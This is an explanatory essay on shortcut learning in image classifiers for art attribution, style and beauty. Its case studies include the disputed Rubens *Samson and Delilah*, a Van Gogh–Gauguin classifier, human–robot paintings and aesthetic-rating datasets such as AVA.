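The most famous dispute over an attribution classifier concerns *Samson and Delilah*, which the National Gallery in London bought as a Rubens in 1980. Rubens is said to have painted the subject for an Antwerp official in about 1609, but his picture disappeared after 1640. The gallery's painting surfaced in Paris in 1929 under another artist's name, and Burchard declared it a Rubens. Sceptics point out that it cuts off Samson's toes, which two seventeenth-century copies of the composition show in full. A classifier that works from patches can't use such evidence.

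In 2021, Art Recognition announced a 91.78% probability that Rubens did not paint the National Gallery's *Samson and Delilah*. The company had compared the painting with 148 uncontested works, and The Batch's *Seeing Through Forgeries* says the training data was 2,392 image segments from Rubens and other artists. Carina Popovici, who co-founded the company and co-wrote the Van Gogh study, said it had repeated the tests and that every patch was classified as fake with a probability above 90%. The company also analyzed another Rubens in the gallery, *A View of Het Steen in the Early Morning*, and found a 98.76% probability that he painted it.

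Repeating the test and getting the same answer from every patch would rule out some accidents, but not a shortcut in the photograph. If the network rejected patches because of the compression in the gallery's image file, it would reject every patch in every test. The result for *Het Steen* is some evidence against such a shortcut, provided the gallery photographed both paintings in the same way. But *Het Steen* is a landscape from about 1636, and one correct answer on an undisputed painting is weak evidence that the network can judge a figure scene from about 1609.

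The exact percentage is also easy to misread, because even a score free of shortcuts is only one piece of evidence. Suppose the score is perfectly accurate for a training set that is half Rubens. Starting from even odds, the score then gives odds of about 11 to 1 against him. A curator who already gave Rubens a 90% chance on other evidence, or odds of 9 to 1 in his favour, should combine the two and arrive at about 45%.

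Elgammal and Finnefrock objected that no one could take the result at face value without a detailed, peer-reviewed account of the method. Finnefrock works for a firm that analyses art scientifically, so he has a commercial interest, but the objection doesn't depend on it. Büttner mainly criticised the comparison. The company said about 200 images were normally enough, but Rubens made some 1,800 painted compositions and 800 oil sketches, so the choice of images matters and the company should disclose it. Rubens also prepared wooden panels, like the one *Samson and Delilah* is painted on, differently from canvases, which changes how they look in a photograph. People can make poor comparisons too. In *Did Rubens Paint This*, Busiakiewicz (2025) criticised a newspaper article for judging the painting against works from decades earlier or later, or of a different size.

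Popovici has since replied to such criticism in Holland's *Masterpiece or cheap copy*. She says the company gives its genuine and contrast sets a similar balance of subjects, chooses contrast works that closely resemble the genuine ones, and varies the lighting and orientation of the training images. In-house art historians build the sets from the scholarly literature. She also admits the company doesn't know for certain how its models reach their conclusions.

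Balancing subjects addresses one of the shortcuts in the table, and varying the lighting may weaken another. Neither removes compression traces if the two sets of images come from different sources. After its analysis of a disputed Raphael contradicted another AI study, the company made its Raphael dataset public, so outsiders can look for such differences. Popovici also reports that the company's models rejected every forgery they analysed by Wolfgang Beltracchi, whose fakes had fooled experts. This is encouraging, but a model that rejected any painting photographed in an unfamiliar way would do the same. The result would be stronger evidence alongside the models' results for genuine works photographed in the same way as the forgeries.

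### A second opinion on the painting

Afifi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. Their study was independent of Art Recognition, but they did it for another company, Art Discovery. Five networks gave *Samson and Delilah* an average score of 0.6547, just above the 0.6080 needed to count as a Rubens, and 255 of its 380 patches looked like his work.

The result supports the attribution only weakly. The researchers used 14 paintings to set the threshold and another 14 to test the classifier. It got about 85% of the test paintings right, or roughly 12. With so few paintings, the true accuracy could be below 60% or above 95%. A slightly higher threshold would also have reversed the result.

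Afifi and colleagues attribute the low score to a restoration in 1982 and to the painting's early style, because they trained the classifier mainly on later works. Both explanations are plausible, but we would also expect a low score if someone else had painted it. Photographs from before the restoration could test the first explanation, and additional securely attributed works from around 1610 could test the second.

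The same classifier rejected another accepted work, *Head of a Young Man*, with a score of 0.4310. The researchers kept the attribution and blamed the training set, which contained few studies of heads. They may well be right, but if experts overrule the classifier whenever it contradicts them, its agreement with them on other paintings is weak evidence for those attributions.

Afifi and colleagues' explanations can also conflict with how the classifier works. It rejected Anthony van Dyck's portrait of Charles I, with none of the 90 patches reaching the threshold, and they relate this partly to the symmetrical composition. But the networks saw only patches, so they couldn't have recognised the composition of the whole painting. They might have responded to Van Dyck's brushwork, which would be the right reason to reject the portrait, or to something in the photograph of it.

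Art Recognition's model rejected every patch of *Samson and Delilah*, while Afifi and colleagues' classifier accepted two-thirds of them, so they can't both be right. To find out why they disagree, researchers could test both classifiers on the same new photographs of the painting, along with panels securely attributed to Rubens and panels by his contemporaries from the same years. The National Gallery told Holland that its own extensive study provides compelling evidence that Rubens painted it.

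Classifiers can also support an attribution. In 2025 Art Recognition concluded that Rubens had partly painted a version of *The Bath of Diana* long thought to be a copy, after 18 of its 29 patches scored above 60%. Büttner praised the software but said a condition report made it clear that the work was not an original. By then he had helped the company assemble training images for Van Dyck.

### Van Gogh, Gauguin and Cubism

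Researchers can look for shortcuts by translating a classifier's decision into terms that people understand, but the terms may be misleading. In *ARTxAI* (2023), Fumanal-Idocin, Andreu-Perez and colleagues separated 291 paintings by Vincent van Gogh from 81 by Paul Gauguin. They trained a network to recognise 27 artistic styles and used it to score each painting for every style. They then looked for simple rules based on these scores and a few properties of heatmaps.

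The score for Synthetic Cubism was one of the best clues that a painting was by Van Gogh. He died in 1890 and Gauguin in 1903, but Synthetic Cubism began in about 1912. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues suggest that the painters may have introduced some of the traits that later defined such movements.

The "Synthetic Cubism" score measures how much a picture resembles, to this network, the training pictures with that label. The resemblance could lie in outlines and flat areas of colour, which would be real evidence of a painter's style, or in how the pictures were photographed. The network was also right about a painting's style only 53% of the time. Van Gogh may have been a forerunner of Cubism, since Cubists did learn from earlier painters, but the three successful rules for him seem to use low, medium and high Cubism scores, in two cases combined with a score for the Early Renaissance, so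 they don't describe him as one.

Another possible shortcut is whether a painter's work was in the training data. The style network was trained on a large online collection. The researchers list the painters they found in both that collection and the one they analysed, and the list includes Van Gogh but not Gauguin. If it is complete, the network was trained on Van Gogh's works but not on Gauguin's, and its scores might differ partly for that reason.

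The rules were right 88% of the time, but always answering "Van Gogh" would be right about 78% of the time. An earlier version with all the features reached 100%, but the researchers discarded it because it used many features they knew should be irrelevant. The Cubism score is anachronistic, which doesn't prove that it is a shortcut but is a good reason to test whether a different photograph of the same painting changes the score.

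### Paintings with a known author

In *Patch-Based Spatial Authorship Attribution in Human–Robot Collaborative Paintings*, Chen and Alves-Oliveira (2026) avoided many of these problems by having new pictures painted. One artist made seven abstract paintings and a robot arm made eight, with the same type of canvas, paint and brushes. The researchers scanned them all with the same settings, cut the scans into patches about 6 mm wide, and converted the patches to greyscale so the classifier couldn't use colour.

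They trained the classifier on 14 paintings at a time and tested it on the fifteenth. It identified 88.8% of the patches correctly and, by majority vote, 13 of the 15 paintings. Random guessing would do that well less than once in 200 attempts, so the classifier had almost certainly learned a real difference between the two sets. Neither the scanner nor a dispute over the labels can explain the result.

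The classifier might still have learned differences in subject rather than in the painter's hand, because the artist worked from the theme "air" while the robot followed images generated from random prompts. The researchers also chose the best version of each network by its accuracy on the painting they were testing, which makes the results look better than they would be on a new painting. They don't claim that the classifier would work for another artist or robot.

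They then applied it to five paintings that the artist and the robot had made together. Here they knew who had taken part but not who had made every stroke, so they couldn't count mistakes. Instead they marked 1,640 patches where both seemed to have contributed and measured how uncertain the classifier was, using

*H* = −*P* log₂ *P* − (1 − *P*) log₂(1 − *P*),

where *P* is the probability it gives to the human rather than the robot. *H* is 0 when the classifier is certain and 1 when it is evenly split. The median was 0.18 for the shared patches, compared with 0.11 for the human's own paintings and 0.13 for the robot's.

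The classifier was less certain about shared patches, but an *H* of 0.18 still means that it gave one of the two painters a probability of about 97%. About a third of the shared patches had an *H* above 0.5, roughly twice the proportion in the other paintings. Someone who used uncertainty to find shared work would miss most of it. Overlapping strokes may also confuse the classifier even when one painter made them all. The researchers could check this by marking overlapping strokes in the unshared paintings.

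In a more complete experiment, researchers could film the artist and the robot to record which of them made each stroke, give them the same subjects, and photograph the results with several cameras. They could also ask a second artist to imitate the first. This would show how often a method mistakes an imitator's work for the painter's, or a difference between cameras for a difference between painters. It couldn't establish the error rate for Rubens, because his paintings have aged for four centuries and he trained his assistants himself.

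For old paintings, the closest equivalent is a verdict published before new evidence appears. Holland reports that Art Recognition gave a disputed Van Gogh self-portrait in Oslo a 97% chance of being genuine, and that researchers using conventional methods later reached the same conclusion. A single case could be luck, and companies have reason to publicise their successes. If they recorded all their verdicts in advance, outsiders could count how many were later contradicted by documents or laboratory tests, but the count would cover only the paintings for which such evidence turned up.

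## Can a shortcut be defined for artistic style and beauty?

A shortcut in a style or beauty classifier can be defined only against a standard that someone has chosen. Almost everyone would reject some cues, such as file compression, and engineers can test for these as they would in any other classifier. Competent people disagree about other cues, such as a painting's subject or a photograph's strong colours, so a classifier that relies on them can have a shortcut by one person's standard but not by another's.

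### Where the labels come from

Art historians often name a style long after its artists have died, and one painting can have features of several styles. Elgammal, Mazzone and colleagues (2018), in *The Shape of Art History in the Eyes of the Machine*, trained networks on pictures from the website WikiArt, which sorted 81,449 paintings by 1,119 artists into 27 styles. They merged these into 20 classes and dropped Symbolism, because WikiArt had wrongly put paintings from various other styles under that label. They describe the remaining labels as noisy too.

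Style labels also refer to different kinds of things. "Early Renaissance" names a period, "Cubism" names a way of treating form, and "ukiyo-e" (Japanese for "pictures of the floating world") originally named the pictures' subject matter. A cue can therefore be part of what one label means but incidental to another.

Beauty labels are usually averages of people's ratings. The best-known collection, AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis), has about 255,000 photographs from DPChallenge, a website where photography enthusiasts enter themed contests and score each other's pictures from 1 to 10. Each picture has about 210 votes, and networks learn to predict the mean score. Some researchers use a yes-or-no label instead, calling a picture pleasing if its mean score is above 5.

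### How much raters disagree

*Modeling, Quantifying, and Predicting Subjectivity of Image Aesthetics* (Jang, Lee and Lee, 2022) shows two AVA photographs with almost the same mean score, about 5.92. The first photograph's votes cluster around the mean, while the second's spread across the whole scale. Both count as "pleasing", although many voters disagreed about the second. Collecting more votes would make the mean more precise but wouldn't resolve this disagreement. If individual votes have a standard deviation of 1.5, the mean of 210 votes is already accurate to about 0.1.

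Scores for the same photographs also vary between surveys. Bartho, Thoemmes and Redies (2023), in *Predicting beauty, liking, and aesthetic quality*, studied about 4,100 AVA photographs, each of which 30 to 40 people had rated again in an online survey. The correlation between the original contest scores and the survey scores was only 0.49, so a classifier that predicted the contest scores perfectly would explain about a quarter of the variation in the survey scores. Bartho and colleagues suggest that the different procedures may be responsible, and the smaller number of survey ratings probably adds some noise.

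Disagreement about labels limits the accuracy that any classifier can reach, even one that uses no shortcuts. Suppose two art historians give different style labels to 30% of a set of paintings. A classifier that gives each painting one label can agree with at most one of them on each of those paintings, so its accuracy averaged over the two can't exceed 85% (0.7 + 0.3/2). Similarly, if 90% of people agree about the beauty of half the photographs in a set and 60% agree about the other half, even a perfect predictor of the majority view will match a randomly chosen person only 75% of the time.

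Elgammal and colleagues' best network labelled 63.7% of test paintings correctly. Faulty or debatable labels probably account for some of the errors. To find out how many, researchers would need several art historians to label the same paintings independently.

People agree on some aesthetic judgments. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment with Rich Attributes*, collected about 25 ratings for each of 31,220 photographs and found that raters agreed most about pictures with a mean above 4 out of 5. A mean near either end of the scale leaves less room for disagreement, but raters agreed less about pictures near the bottom than about those near the top.

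### Are subject and date part of a style?

Elgammal and colleagues gave their networks style labels but no dates. When they examined how the networks represented 1,485 Western paintings from 1400 to 2000, they found the paintings arranged roughly in order of date. In one network, the paintings formed a circle that ran from the Renaissance through the Baroque and Impressionism to abstract and pop art. The strongest correlation between a painting's date and its position in a network's representation was 0.81.

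The researchers' explanation is that styles close in time often look alike. The networks might also have detected signs of age, such as cracked paint or yellowed varnish. This is conjecture, but a correlation with date can't rule it out.

Whether such a cue would be a shortcut depends on what style means. According to Elgammal and colleagues, art historians define styles by both the work itself and the culture and history of its time and place. By that standard, a clue to the date is relevant evidence. The art historian Heinrich Wölfflin instead separated a picture's form from its subject and expression. He distinguished Renaissance from Baroque painting by five contrasts. One is between linear pictures, with firm outlines, and painterly ones, where shapes merge. Another is between planar pictures, arranged in layers parallel to the surface, and recessional ones, which lead the eye into depth.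 By Wölfflin's standard, a network that recognised Baroque paintings by their saints or old varnish would be using a shortcut.

Elgammal and colleagues had art historians rate 1,000 paintings on each of Wölfflin's five contrasts. In each network, the representation's direction of greatest variation correlated best with the planar–recessional ratings (0.37 to 0.53). But in the network they describe in most detail, that direction also seemed to separate figurative paintings from abstract ones. The researchers offer both interpretations, so the result doesn't show whether the network relied on form or on subject.

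Paintings of the same subject in different styles would help to separate subject from style. In *ST-SACLF*, Vijendran, Li and colleagues (2024) redrew training paintings in the style of others so that their classifier would rely more on what a painting shows. An engineer who followed Wölfflin would have the opposite aim, and would want to vary the subject and keep the style.

It is harder to say whether pigment is a shortcut. The Impressionists used bright new colours that nineteenth-century manufacturers sold, such as cobalt blue and cadmium yellow. Someone who shares Wölfflin's view could accept the blue as part of how a picture looks but reject it as a clue to the picture's date. The same blue pixels provide both the look and the clue, so no test of the network could show which of the two it was using.

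### Why was AI-made Art Nouveau easier to recognise?

In *ArtBrain*, Rammuni Silva, Lotfi and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to name both the style and the source of a picture. Their collection has 60,000 human artworks and 125,015 pictures from two image generators, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion. The table gives F1 scores, which combine how often the classifier is right when it uses a label and how often it gives that label to pictures that should have it. A perfect score is 1.

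| Style | Human | Latent Diffusion | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art Nouveau | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Impressionism | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Realism | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Ukiyo-e | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean of all ten styles | 0.69 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The classifier almost never confused the three sources, so nearly all its mistakes were about style.

"Art Nouveau" means different things in the first two columns. The researchers made every AI picture with the prompt "A painting in … art style", filling in the name of the style, and used that name as the label. Anyone can check that label against the prompt, whereas the label on a human artwork is someone's judgement. A score of 0.99 therefore shows that the classifier can recover the style name in the prompt, which may be easier than recognising what art historians call Art Nouveau.

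Rammuni Silva and colleagues didn't test what caused the gap, so the possible explanations are conjecture. A generator that receives the same short prompt thousands of times may keep producing a stereotype, such as a woman with flowing hair surrounded by flowers, while human artists varied much more. Some of the human paintings may be mislabeled or combine several styles. A generator may also add an incidental feature to some styles more than others. For example, the researchers noticed photo frames in most of their early AI pictures and told Stable Diffusion to leave them out. They didn't give Latent Diffusion that instruction, so frames might have helped the classifier there, but they are unlikely to explain Stable Diffusion's even higher scores.

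Neither picture size nor the way the network was chosen explains the results. Stable Diffusion's pictures were larger than the rest, but they were the same size in all ten styles, so size couldn't reveal the style. The researchers used the test pictures to choose the final version of the network for both human and AI pictures, which may have raised both sets of scores.

Researchers could test the first two explanations by asking art historians to label human and AI pictures without knowing which is which. If the historians also agreed more about the AI pictures, those pictures would probably be clearer examples of their styles. Researchers could also train a classifier on AI pictures alone and test it on human ones. Poor results would suggest that it had learned patterns specific to the generators instead of the style.

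### What predicts a beauty score?

A vote on DPChallenge may depend on more than beauty. Parraga, Penacchio and colleagues (2025), in *Aesthetics Without Semantics*, point out that voters may favour a picture because it fits the contest's title, such as a pet with unruly fur in "Bad hair day". A network trained on the scores is given only the picture, not the title, so it could learn to score untidy pets as beautiful. A picture's subject can also bring back memories or feelings that influence the vote.

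To reduce these effects, Parraga and colleagues collected 5,684 photographs of natural scenes without people, animals or human-made objects. AVA also contains few pictures that most people would call ugly, because photographers don't enter them in contests. The researchers therefore asked 40 students to edit some of the scenes to make them as beautiful or as ugly as possible, and software applied the students' uglifying edits to more scenes. The final collection had 10,426 pictures, each with 100 ratings. The table shows how strongly three image properties correlated with beauty:

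| Property | AVA | Unedited natural scenes | Natural scenes including edited versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast at several scales | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Colourfulness (distance from grey) | −0.02 | 0.20 | −0.22 |
| Colourfulness (as people perceive it) | −0.01 | 0.36 | −0.03 |

The first measure of colourfulness correlated positively with beauty in the unedited scenes, but negatively once the edited ones were included. The students had made scenes ugly both by draining their colour and by exaggerating it. The size of the reversal depends partly on the proportion of uglified pictures, which the researchers set at 37% of the collection. They acknowledge that direct comparisons with AVA are problematic, because its pictures are rich in meaning, people rated them under contest themes, and AVA leans towards beautiful pictures and has few extreme examples.

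Colourfulness looks spurious if a cue must still predict the label in new data, because its correlation with beauty changes. But it could still be part of beauty if people like moderately strong colours and dislike both dull and garish ones. The changing correlation shows only that "more colour is better" is a bad rule.

Bartho and colleagues found similar instability across twelve collections of photographs, paintings and AI-generated pictures. They took 500 pictures from each and compared 20 image properties with ratings of beauty, liking or aesthetic quality. Most properties correlated positively with the ratings in some collections and negatively in others. The best combinations of properties explained between 4% and 24% of the variation in ratings. At the 5% significance level they used, about 14 of the 276 correlations could appear significant by chance, so a few of the reversals may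 not be real.

Only three properties correlated positively with beauty ratings wherever the correlation was significant: the picture's size in pixels, its width relative to its height, and a measure of how much of its contrast comes from fine rather than coarse detail. Size was therefore one of the most consistent predictors of beauty, though few people would consider it part of beauty, since a photograph doesn't become more beautiful when someone saves a larger copy. Size may still have influenced the raters, who saw larger or sharper pictures on their screens.

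### Which cues are in dispute?

The cues in these studies differ in how many people would reject them. The table gives a rough classification:

| Cue | Would people reject it? |
|---|---|
| File size, or compression too slight to see | Almost everyone, for both style and beauty |
| Camera used to photograph a painting | Almost everyone |
| Size in pixels | Most people, although it can influence raters |
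| Fit with a contest's title | Most people, except when judging that contest |
| Subject | Disputed for both style and beauty |
| Date | Disputed for style |
| Strong colour | Disputed for beauty, but part of some styles |

Engineers can test for the first two without defining style or beauty, by comparing the classifier's predictions for two files or photographs of the same picture, as with attribution. Rammuni Silva and colleagues displayed Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* on a laptop and photographed the screen with a phone. The two versions looked very similar to people, but the classifier's predictions changed drastically.

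They also found that raising or lowering the picture's contrast could change the predictions significantly. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because painters choose their contrasts, so a large enough change may alter the style. Both tests used only one painting, so they don't show how often the classifier makes such errors.

### Two panels and one classifier

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph beautiful only if it is well composed and strongly coloured. Panel A thinks good composition alone makes a photograph beautiful, while Panel B thinks it needs strong colour as well.

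| Photographs | Number | Classifier | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well composed, strong colour | 400 | Beautiful | Beautiful | Beautiful |
| Well composed, muted colour | 100 | Not beautiful | Beautiful | Not beautiful |
| Poorly composed, strong colour | 100 | Not beautiful | Not beautiful | Not beautiful |
| Poorly composed, muted colour | 400 | Not beautiful | Not beautiful | Not beautiful |

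The classifier is always right by Panel B's standard. It is 90% accurate by Panel A's, but its worst-group accuracy is 0% because it gets every well-composed picture with muted colour wrong. If an engineer mutes the colours of the first 400 pictures, the classifier changes its answer on all of them, which Panel A counts as 400 mistakes and Panel B as none. Colour is therefore a shortcut by Panel A's standard and a core feature by Panel B's, even though the classifier and the pictures are the same.

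Retraining the classifier on Panel A's labels could remove the shortcut, but by Panel B's standard it would then get the 100 well-composed, muted pictures wrong.

Averaging the panels' opinions hides their disagreement. If Panel A has more members, the majority will call the 100 muted pictures beautiful and colour will be a shortcut, but colour will be a core feature if Panel B has more. Adding a few raters could therefore change whether a cue counts as a shortcut, even if nobody changes their mind.

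The panels would still agree that a classifier makes a mistake if it calls the poorly composed, strongly coloured pictures beautiful, or if it changes its answer when someone saves the same picture in another file format.

### Predicting the spread of opinion

Instead of one score, a classifier can predict how opinions will be distributed. Jang and colleagues rescale the votes to run from 0 to 1 and fit a beta distribution, a curve whose shape depends on two numbers, *α* and *β*. They then calculate three probabilities:

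- definitely pleasing: (*α* − 1)/(*α* + *β*)
- definitely unpleasing: (*β* − 1)/(*α* + *β*)
- uncertain: 2/(*α* + *β*)

A picture with *α* = 13 and *β* = 7 has a mean of 0.65 and an uncertainty of 0.1. A second picture with *α* = 2.6 and *β* = 1.4 has the same mean but an uncertainty of 0.5, so users can see that it divides opinion.

The spread of votes is much harder to predict than the mean. On AVA, the best correlation between predicted and actual standard deviations was about 0.33, compared with 0.72 for mean scores. The method also assumes that votes have a single peak, which was true of about 95% of AVA pictures. The two panels' votes on the 100 muted pictures would have two peaks, one at each end of the scale. Even a perfect forecast would show only that people disagree about a picture, not that they disagree about its colour.

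However, if a classifier predicts how many people will call a photograph beautiful, anyone can check the forecast by asking 200 more people, even though nobody can verify that the photograph is beautiful. This suggests defining a shortcut as a cue that changes the classifier's forecast but not the votes, which doesn't require agreement about beauty. Engineers could mute a picture's colours, ask new raters to judge both versions, and compare the change in votes with the change in the forecast.

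If a shortcut is a feature that predicts ratings without influencing the raters, compression they can't see is a shortcut, and strong colour is not if it affects their ratings. But a contest's title or the size of the picture on the screen would also count as legitimate if it changed the votes. The classifier would be predicting the raters' opinions, including the effects of influences they might reject.

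### Modelling each rater

A classifier can also learn each person's taste separately. It would ignore colour for Panel A's members and use colour for Panel B's, so neither panel would say it used a shortcut. Yang and colleagues built their collection for this purpose. It has ratings from 438 people, about 1,800 each on average, along with their age, gender, education, experience of art and photography, and personality. They report that a model performed better when given this personal information.

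Few users will rate 1,800 pictures. If a user has rated only ten, a model may rely heavily on personal information, which could create a new shortcut. For example, if most women in the data preferred muted colours, the model might recommend muted pictures to a woman who loves strong colours. A person's ratings can also depart from their own standard. Someone may rate a photograph highly because a famous photographer took it and still deny that fame makes a photograph beautiful.

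Some decisions also need one standard for everyone. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a program that scores how attractive pictures are, selected about 1.2 billion images for a public collection. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on this collection. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) audits the filter's effect on the collection and notes that researchers had not yet explored the consequences of aesthetic filtering in detail.

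A scorer's preferences can change the makeup of such a collection. Suppose 10% of the available pictures have strong colours, and a filter keeps 30% of those but only 10% of the rest. Strongly coloured pictures will then make up 25% of the filtered collection. Panel B might call this good selection and Panel A might call it bias, but a generator trained on the collection will learn from the same pictures either way.

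### Writing the standard down

The people who commission a classifier can state which cues count. A photography magazine might tell its judges to assess composition and focus and to ignore colour. Colour would then be a shortcut by definition, and engineers could test for it by changing a picture's colours and checking whether the score changes.

Judges may find it hard to follow such instructions. In Yang and colleagues' survey, raters scored composition, colour, light and other qualities separately, but most of these scores still correlated with one another at around 0.5. This may be because good photographers do several things well, or because a picture's colours influence what people think of its composition. The magazine could test for the influence of colour by showing its judges the same photographs in colour and in black and white. If their composition scores changed, the labels would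 contain the shortcut before any training began.

A written standard can also leave out distinctions that experts care about. Wölfflin's five contrasts are one such standard for style. Elgammal and colleagues found that these contrasts had almost no linear correlation with the direction that separated Impressionism from Post-Impressionism in a network's representation. A classifier restricted to the five contrasts might be free of shortcuts by Wölfflin's standard and still be unable to tell Monet's style from Cézanne's.
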